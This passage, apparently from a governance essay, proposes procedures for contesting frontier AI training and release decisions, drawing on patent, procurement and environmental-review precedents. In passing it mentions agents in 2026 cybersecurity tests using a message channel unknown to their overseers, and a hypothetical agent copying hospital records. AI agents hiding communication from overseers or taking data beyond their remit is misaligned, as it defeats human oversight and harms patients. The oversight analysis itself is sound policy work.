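Suppose the forum finds that a developer never tested whether its new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. If the developer may choose its own correction, it could satisfy the forum by running the test, removing the ability, offering the model only to customers it has vetted, or dropping the release.

But the developer learns from repeated refusals what to build. If the forum turns down a tested model and then one without the dangerous ability, the developer will conclude that only vetted access will pass. The forum has then designed the release without saying so, and next year the developer will not propose anything else. This is inhibitory control, and the rule that the developer writes its own correction does not prevent it.

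Some of this teaching is welcome. A right to challenge should lead developers to learn public rules, such as running a required test before anyone asks. Refusals become a problem when they convey a preference that no rule contains. To reduce this problem, the forum could be required to state all its objections in its first ruling. It could then reject the developer's second attempt only for failing to meet one of them or because of new evidence. A cap on the total delay for each release would also help. In the earlier example, a one-month cap would limit the panel's leverage to $50 million, however many objections it raised.

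These rules would sometimes protect a bad decision, because a forum that overlooked a danger in the first round might be unable to raise it in the second. A developer could also exploit them by changing a few words and waiting for the delay to run out. The developer should therefore have to answer each of the forum's findings in writing, and a court should be able to check that it did.

### Review of the reviewer

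Both sides would need a right of appeal, the developer against a delay and the challenger against the forum's refusal to order one. If only the developer could appeal, the forum would learn that refusing a delay is safer, because a refusal could not be overturned.

Then someone has to review the appeal court as well, and so on. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this: "There is no last checker, only the next one." But nobody has to be at the top. A court could check that the forum keeps to its grounds, the legislature could change the grounds, and voters could replace the legislators, as in the separation of powers that Braithwaite wanted to extend. They could all still share the same mistaken belief about a model.

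A court can review a panel's decision only if the panel's reasons fit its conclusion, and voting does not guarantee that they will. The table adapts an example from Pettit to a panel of three people who each vote on three statements.

| Panel member | This model is dangerous | A dangerous model's release must wait | This release must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
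| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, yet the panel finds that the model is dangerous, holds that dangerous models must wait, and lets this one go ahead. A developer or challenger appealing the decision would have no coherent reasoning to dispute. Pettit points out that no voting procedure that treats all members and all questions alike can avoid such inconsistency for every pattern of opinion.

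He uses the example to argue against government by referendum, since millions of voters cannot notice an inconsistency and repair it, while a small panel can by agreeing on its reasons first and letting them determine the result. The same argument applies to letting the public vote directly on each release, because people could then challenge the result only by winning more votes.

### Who can say no?

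Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the most detailed recent proposal for an outside power to stop a developer. They argue that people give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody can refuse. By their definition, control exists when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it in time to change the outcome, and are accountable if they fail to use that power.

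They would put three questions to every laboratory, and also to investors, governments and companies that use AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A laboratory that has never stopped anything may say so instead.

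Their first measure adds a named owner to the record that a laboratory would write before each important decision. The public would see a summary naming the owner and anyone who overrode a warning. The evidence and the objectors' names would stay with a supervisor, so that a junior engineer could object without being punished for it. Reviewers would later judge whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered the warning, not whether the decision had turned out well. Otherwise owners might avoid hard decisions, as a surgeon might turn away the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

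The second measure is the supervisor, an independent team inside each laboratory with the same access as employees. All participating laboratories would pay into a fund that finances the team, so that no laboratory could cut off a critic's funding. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. It could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The person who holds this power would not report to the chief executive and could not be dismissed by the laboratory.

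The third measure is a pair of published clocks, one for building each new system and one for checking it. Rosenbacke and colleagues use them to warn of "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory starts on the next system before anyone has resolved open questions about the last one. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, or that any particular ratio between the two is safe. Each laboratory would publish in advance what it must finish before taking the next major step. The supervisor would keep both clocks, because the laboratory could otherwise start one late or stop the other early.

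For now they ask only for publication, which one laboratory can do without waiting for its rivals. Later, a contract would give the supervisor the power to stop decisions. It would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed, so that early signers would not fall behind their rivals. Legislation would follow. They compare these measures with fifty older mechanisms, such as football referees and outside auditors, but offer the comparisons as illustrations, not as evidence that the measures would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they develop tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the idea.

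### Is the supervisor a reviewer or a commander?

The proposal draws on the example of bank supervisors, who can order a bank to take specific steps, such as raising more capital. The AI supervisor could only halt three kinds of action and could not tell engineers what to build instead, so formally it would be a reviewer with a strong power to suspend action.

The outline leaves too much open when measured against the five limits. The supervisor would act on its own concerns, without having to wait for a challenge. The published list covers which actions it may halt, but not for what reasons or for how long. A developer that wanted to start a large training run would therefore need the supervisor's goodwill, and the supervisor could demand concessions in return, like the panel in the example of the $50 million month. In that form, the supervisor would command the three decisions that matter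 most.

Rosenbacke and colleagues list most of the missing limits as rules to write at the contract stage. The rules would specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it can last, provide a fast right of appeal, and require a published name and reason for every override. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act. Under these rules, it would review the developer's decisions rather than command the developer. A contract that created the power to stop before anyone had agreed the rules would put the supervisor in command and then try to limit it.

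It is less clear that the outside body could stop a developer's decisions without taking command of them. It would define what counts as a completed review, hear concerns that the laboratory's board had not settled, and extend emergency stops. Yet under its suggested terms, it would be neither a regulator nor a standards body, and its five to seven members would judge whether laboratories have answered the three questions. By adding to the definition of a completed review, the body could lengthen the review and delay the developer's next step. That is a power to make rules, and it would be safer with a legislature or with a regulator that has to consult the public.

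Even a well-limited supervisor would not let the people affected by a developer's decisions contest them. The proposal gives Hugging Face, for example, no right to ask a supervisor at OpenAI to stop a decision, or to get an answer. Adding a right to submit a concern and receive a written reply would take little effort, and it would require the supervisor to listen to the outsiders it protects.

### The case for the developer's last word

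Wang would leave release decisions, though not customers' use of a model, to the developer or another authority close to it. The paper uses six criteria to compare control by developers with control by the organisations that use their models. Developers do well on only one, seeing the dangers of advanced models early. They do badly on avoiding concentrated power and on providing controls that work across several suppliers' systems, and they score weak or moderate on bearing the consequences of their decisions. The case for leaving release decisions to them therefore depends on what they know, and a supervisor with an employee's access would know much of the same.

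Wang also reports figures from Stanford University's 2026 review of AI. Companies produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40. Wang uses these figures to argue against letting developers control how customers use their models. They are at least as good a reason not to let developers be the only judges of a release, since outsiders are seeing less of the evidence behind it.

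One of Wang's objections does count against the supervisor, who loses neither the sales nor the treatment after wrongly blocking a model that would have helped doctors. Rosenbacke and colleagues want checkers who have something to lose, but a damaged reputation is a small loss compared with the developer's or the patients'. This is a good reason to limit the supervisor to temporary stops and written reasons, and to let the developer decide again afterwards. It is a weaker reason to have no supervisor, because the developer also doesn't bear the whole loss when a release harms strangers.

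Wang favours a system for approving and recording AI actions that Wang had proposed earlier, and acknowledges the risk of bias. Most of the paper's evidence concerns companies that use AI, so it is a better guide to their decisions than to developers' decisions about training or release. Its division of authority is still useful for drafting a reviewer's powers. A forum could delay a release because the developer had not tested the model for medical errors. But if it made its consent depend on which treatments each hospital may use the model for, it would be directing the hospitals as well as the developer.

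## What would a workable procedure for challenging a training or release decision look like?

A reviewer can question a developer without directing it if the reviewer acts only when someone brings a challenge on listed grounds, imposes only temporary remedies and lets the developer write the correction. Older procedures for challenging European patents, US government contracts and US infrastructure approvals already work roughly like this. In none of them may the body that hears the challenge simply replace the challenged decision with its own.

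### Patents: anyone may object, and the owner rewrites

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. Under Article 99 of the *European Patent Convention*, anyone may oppose a patent, for a fee, within nine months of the European Patent Office (EPO) granting it. Opponents don't have to show that the patent harms them, but they may rely only on three grounds, which don't include the price the owner charges. The EPO's *Oppositions* summarises the grounds: the invention is not patentable, the patent doesn't describe it well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, or the patent covers more than the original application did.

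Three examiners decide the opposition, and their chair is never the person who chaired the division that granted the patent. They can uphold the patent, revoke it or keep it in amended form, but they cannot impose an amendment, because Article 113, in the EPO's *Chapter I*, restricts them to text that the owner has submitted or agreed. Suppose a patent covers every office chair with wheels, and an opponent finds an older chair that had them. The owner could narrow the patent to chairs whose wheels lock when nobody is sitting in them. According to the EPO's *Decisions taken by the examining or opposition divisions*, the examiners may suggest that wording themselves but can adopt it only if the owner approves. If the owner refuses every wording that would fix the problem, they revoke the patent.

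Open standing has not overwhelmed the office. The EPO reports that opponents challenged 2.1% of granted patents in 2025, with rates from 0.5% in digital technology to 8.5% in food and farming. But the procedure is slow. A straightforward opposition took 19.1 months on average, and parties appeal about 42% of decisions. At the end of 2025, the appeal boards had 2,220 technical cases waiting, 234 of them for more than two years (EPO, 2026).

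While an opposition is pending, the patent stays in force and its owner can sue people for infringing it. WIPO's *Opposition systems* explains that someone who is sued can join the opposition under certain conditions. The delay is tolerable because revocation cancels a patent from the start, but nothing comparable can cancel published model weights.

### Contracts: a pause, a deadline and a recommendation

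When a US federal agency awards a contract, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Only actual or would-be bidders with a direct economic interest may protest. If the protest arrives early enough, the agency must hold the contract until GAO rules, although it can override this stay in urgent cases by giving written reasons. GAO has 100 days to rule. GAO (2026) reports that it met that limit in every protest in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, after extending its deadlines by up to 43 days for a government shutdown.

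GAO can only make recommendations, usually that the agency evaluate the bids again or rewrite its requirements, and the agency still picks the winner. Even so, no agency refused to carry out a recommendation that year.

GAO upheld only 43 of the 412 protests it decided on the merits, or 10%, according to the National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*. That is the lowest rate in annual reports going back to 2001, according to Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026). But protesters obtained some form of relief in 50% of protests, mostly because agencies corrected themselves before GAO ruled. Agencies don't have to say why they do this. The stay is probably one reason, since an agency that knows its evaluation was faulty gains little by defending it for 100 days with the contract on hold.

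A case without a stay supports that reading. The Air Force required bidders for satellite terminals to have certified equipment when they submitted their offers. ATP offered certified terminals for about $300 million. The Air Force chose iGov, which offered terminals for about $180 million but had to modify them and have them certified again. GAO upheld ATP's protest in December 2024. But ATP had not protested within five days of its debriefing, so there was no stay, and iGov had worked throughout the protest.

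More than a month after the ruling, the Air Force asked GAO to let it pay ATP's bidding costs instead of reopening the competition. GAO dismissed the request as late, and the Air Force then refused to reopen the competition, citing cost, delay and national security. GAO (2025) told Congress that ATP had no effective relief, and that the Air Force had made a correction more expensive by letting the work go on. The only remedy GAO could suggest was a special act of Congress to repay what ATP had spent on its bid.

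### Railways: a duty to study, with no required result

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve, and to identify feasible alternatives, but it does not require them to choose the least harmful one. Opponents of a project can sue if they think the study was inadequate.

In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin (Kranz and Perls 2025). The Board's environmental study ran to 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court overturned both the study and the approval because the Board had not fully examined the railway's foreseeable effects, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*.

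The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025. It held that courts owe agencies substantial deference in such cases and that the Board did not have to consider the effects of other projects "separate in time or place" from the railway (quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The Board could therefore leave out the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Court described the statute as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*). The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes that even if a study is deficient, a court should leave the approval in place unless there is reason to believe that more analysis could not cure the fault.

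The decision makes it harder for opponents to stop a project by finding a gap on page 2,000 of a study. Winning also achieves less, because a project may go ahead while the agency repairs the study. The duty to answer the public has weakened too. The White House Council on Environmental Quality used to require agencies to respond to comments on a draft study, but it withdrew its rules in 2025, so much now depends on each agency's own procedures.

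### An illustrative procedure for frontier models

The table combines these parts into an illustrative procedure for large frontier developers. Nobody has tested it, and its time limits are guesses that a legislature would need to check against how long real evaluations take.

| Part | Rule | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer publishes a notice at least 10 days before it starts a training run above a set amount of computing, tests a model with advanced hacking abilities with its safeguards off, or releases a model | New, because patents and contracts already have a public date |
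| Standing | Anyone may object within 10 days of the notice; the forum joins similar objections | Patent opposition |
| Grounds | A skipped test that the law or the developer's policy requires; a documented warning without an answer; a claim about risk that the developer's own results contradict; a specific and serious danger that the developer never studied | A closed list from patents; the duty to study from environmental review |
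| Record | The developer files its decision record; the forum relies only on material that both sides could comment on | Patent opposition |
| Confidential evidence | Outside lawyers and experts, bound to secrecy, read it on the objector's behalf | Procurement protests |
| Forum | Three specialists who have not worked on the model or recently for the developer or a rival | Patent opposition; GAO's independence from the agencies it judges |
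| Standstill | 10 days for objections; if the forum admits one, until its ruling, by day 30 at the latest; 45 days in total | Procurement protests, with a shorter limit |
| Remedy | Written findings and one reconsideration, in which the developer chooses the correction | All three procedures |
| Cost | A small fee, which the developer refunds to a successful objector; a fund for groups that cannot pay for experts | Fee from patents, refund from procurement protests |

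There is no good precedent for what should trigger a challenge. A patent office publishes its grants, but a developer can start a test without telling anyone, so the procedure depends on a duty to give notice. One notice could cover a whole programme of tests, but resuming tests after a security incident would require a new notice.

That rule would have delayed the restart of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 by about ten days, but the delay alone would not have fixed anything. OpenAI's leaders did not yet know about the agents' message channel, so their notice would have left it out. The rule could have helped only if people had gathered the earlier warnings while compiling the record.

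Letting anyone object, as the patent system does, would probably draw far more objections to each frontier model than a typical patent receives, because frontier models are few and famous. The procedure therefore has to filter objections by limiting the grounds and requiring evidence. An objector would need only enough evidence to justify a review, a lower standard of proof that suits decisions whose harm has not happened yet.

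The fourth ground needs the most careful wording, because a critic can always name one more danger. *Seven County* offers a boundary, but copying it would exclude too much. A developer that could ignore everything downstream could ignore most of what a general-purpose model does, because other people put it to use. A better rule might require the developer to study what its model can do in the hands of ordinary users, determined criminals and anyone who steals it, but not every product that other companies build on it.

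Procurement protests are a closer model for handling confidential evidence than the data-protection cases, in which a court may read a trade secret that the challenger never sees. GAO can let a protester's outside lawyers read the confidential record on condition that they do not share it with their client. A hospital association could similarly have a security expert read test results that the association would never see. Some material, such as working instructions for an attack, may be too dangerous to show even to the expert, in which case the forum's staff would have to read it and describe it to the expert in general terms.

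The length of the standstill matters to both sides. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model held the lead in capability for a median of about seven weeks. GAO's 100 days is about twice that, so a developer with the best model could lose its whole advantage while waiting for a ruling. Long delays would also hurt objectors, because a ruling that took as long as a patent opposition would usually come long after the developer had replaced the model. The 45-day limit is slightly shorter than the median lead.

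Cohen and Suzor expect that companies that want more people to take part in governing AI will need to cover the direct costs of people not already involved. They are writing about participation in general, but the point is stronger here because an objector has ten days to read a technical record, and few charities employ anyone who could do it.

Parts of this illustration resemble published proposals. The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues would place inside each laboratory also has limited power to stop decisions, and their decision record could serve as the record here. They also mention "regulatory markets", an option on the UN scientific panel's list, in which companies buy oversight from government-licensed private supervisors. Such supervisors could staff the forum. Unlike either idea by itself, the illustration lets outsiders start the case and gives them a right to an answer.

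### One release, day by day

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model that can operate a customer's computer. It publishes its notice on day 0 and schedules the release for day 21. Its policy requires it to test the finished model's ability to break into other systems. The public summary gives a date for that test and a later date for the end of training.

An association of hospitals notices the gap and objects on day 6, arguing that the developer tested a version of the model that it will not release. On day 9 a rival company files an objection calling the model unsafe but gives no evidence, and a campaign group files one opposing all models of this kind. Objections close on day 10. On day 12 the forum admits the hospitals' objection. It rejects the rival's for lack of evidence and the campaign group's because it matches none of the grounds. The two rejected objectors get written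 reasons and can appeal to a court.

The developer replies on day 17 that the last two weeks of training affected only the model's writing style. The hospitals' security expert then spends four days with the training logs under a secrecy order and finds that those weeks also included practice tasks with network tools. After a hearing on day 24, the forum rules on day 28 that the developer skipped a test its own policy requires. It makes no finding that the model is dangerous.

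The developer chooses to repeat the test, which takes four days. The earlier version succeeded in 12% of the break-in exercises and the finished one succeeds in 19%, below the 25% at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. On day 33 the developer files the result, answers the forum's finding in writing and confirms its decision to release. The forum takes until day 36 to check that the answer is complete. The model comes out on day 37, 16 days late.

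The developer loses about a third of a typical seven-week lead to the delay, which it could have avoided by repeating the test as soon as it read the objection on day 6. It could then have filed the new result by day 13, the forum could have closed the case, and the release could have gone ahead on day 21. Many US agencies similarly correct themselves before GAO rules.

The hospitals have learned that the released model is better at breaking into computers than the company had believed. If they think a 25% limit is far too high, they would have to ask a legislature for a stricter one.

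The procedure needs adjusting for a training run, because there is no finished model to test on day 0. An objector could instead show that the developer ignored a warning about one of its practice environments, or that it has no plan for testing the model during training. A late objection need not destroy months of work, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest. Unless the objection concerned the practice environments, the forum could let the run continue but make the developer wait before giving the model tools and network access.

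### Would it only produce delay?

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argued that American lawyers rely too much on procedure to make government legitimate and accountable. In his view, extra hearings, studies and lawsuits slow agencies down, and well-funded interests use them to block action the public needs. Critics of procedure often cite environmental review. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, write that some courts had turned a procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* describes a gold mine in Alaska that began production 17 years late because of reviews and litigation.

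Both pieces come from critics of the law. Schiff and Yates wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, and lawyers who represented a mining association in the railway case helped write the Bloomberg Law article. Still, the railway case partly supports their complaint. The Board finished its study in August 2021, but the Supreme Court didn't decide whether it was good enough until May 2025. GAO, which has a statutory deadline, settles disputes over contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in a little over three months. The contrast suggests that much of the delay comes from having no deadline, and a forum for AI models could have one.

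A deadline also creates the risk of a shallow review. Thirty days are enough to establish that a developer skipped a test, but may be too few to establish that a test was badly designed. In the illustration, if the forum cannot decide in time, the developer could go ahead with the forum's doubts on the public record, so objectors would lose some good cases.

Bagley's concern about procedures that hold back public bodies also supports the objectors in one respect, because here the forum is the public body. A rich developer could sue over every admitted objection, secrecy order and day of standstill until the forum stopped admitting objections. The court that reviews the forum would therefore need a short deadline too, and appeals should not suspend a standstill unless the court orders it.

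### Rivals and secrets

A competitor might object only to delay a better product. If a month's delay would earn it $20 million, a $1,000 fee would not deter it, and a fee high enough to do so would shut out hospital associations, so fees are a poor way to screen objections.

Procurement protests show that rivals can still be useful. Every GAO protester is a competitor or would-be competitor, and ATP exposed a real fault in the Air Force's decision because it knew the equipment and had lost the contract. A missing test matters no matter who reports it. The forum can refuse objections without evidence, as in the example, and make those who repeatedly file them pay the developer's costs.

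The forum should also know who is behind an objection. In European patent oppositions, the real opponent can stay anonymous by having someone else file, according to D Young & Co's *European Patent Office (EPO) Opposition Procedure*. That protects a small firm from retaliation by a powerful patent owner. For frontier models, objectors could tell the forum who pays them and ask it to keep the name from the developer. An employee who objects would need the same protection. A developer might also pay an objector to withdraw, so the forum should be able to continue a case after an objector drops out, as the EPO may.

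Even before anyone objects, a public notice tells competitors that a release is coming, and they may hurry out a model of their own, perhaps with less testing. The notice could leave out the product's features and price, but it has to include enough about the tests for an outsider to find a fault, as the two dates did in the example.

### Developers that leave or refuse

A developer could move abroad to avoid the procedure. A country can still cover releases by applying its law to any model sold there, wherever the developer trained it, as the EU does for general-purpose models. Training is harder to cover, because a run in another country may never fall under that law. Developers are unlikely to move their data centres quickly, given computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but they can put their next ones abroad. Open-weight models are the hardest to cover, because people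 can download them from anywhere.

Developers might also refuse to comply, and GAO's experience is an uncertain guide to whether they would. Agencies nearly always follow GAO's recommendations, but Congress controls their budgets and receives a report on every refusal. Frontier developers don't depend on the legislature in this way. The illustrative procedure therefore needs a court that can fine a developer for giving no notice or hiding its record, as well as for breaking a standstill.

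Governments can also apply pressure as customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want public bodies to include their questions about control in procurement and buy only from suppliers that have answered them. A ministry could also refuse to buy a model whose developer had broken a standstill. That would matter mainly to companies that sell to governments.

Developers could agree to follow the procedure before any law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to New York's clearing house, an association of banks that, before the United States had a central bank, examined its members, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion could hurt a bank. For a voluntary AI forum to have similar power over developers, it would have to offer something they could not do without, such as access to shared security information or cheaper insurance.

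A forum may also fail to use the powers it has. The same paper notes that FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An objector's right to appeal when the forum refuses a standstill partly guards against this, because someone other than the forum can then force a review of the refusal.

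### Decisions that cannot wait

Delaying a release can be dangerous. If an update closes a security hole, ten days' notice would give attackers ten more days to exploit it. US agencies can override GAO's stay of their own decisions in urgent cases, but a developer with the same power and a launch date to meet would probably claim urgency too often. In the illustration, the developer would have to ask the forum's chair for an exception, and the chair would answer within 48 hours and publish the reasons afterwards.

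The opposite emergency is a model that is already causing harm or is about to. Day 30 would be too late to stop an agent that is copying a hospital's records. The short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest suits that situation better than an ordinary objection, provided someone outside the company knows what is happening.
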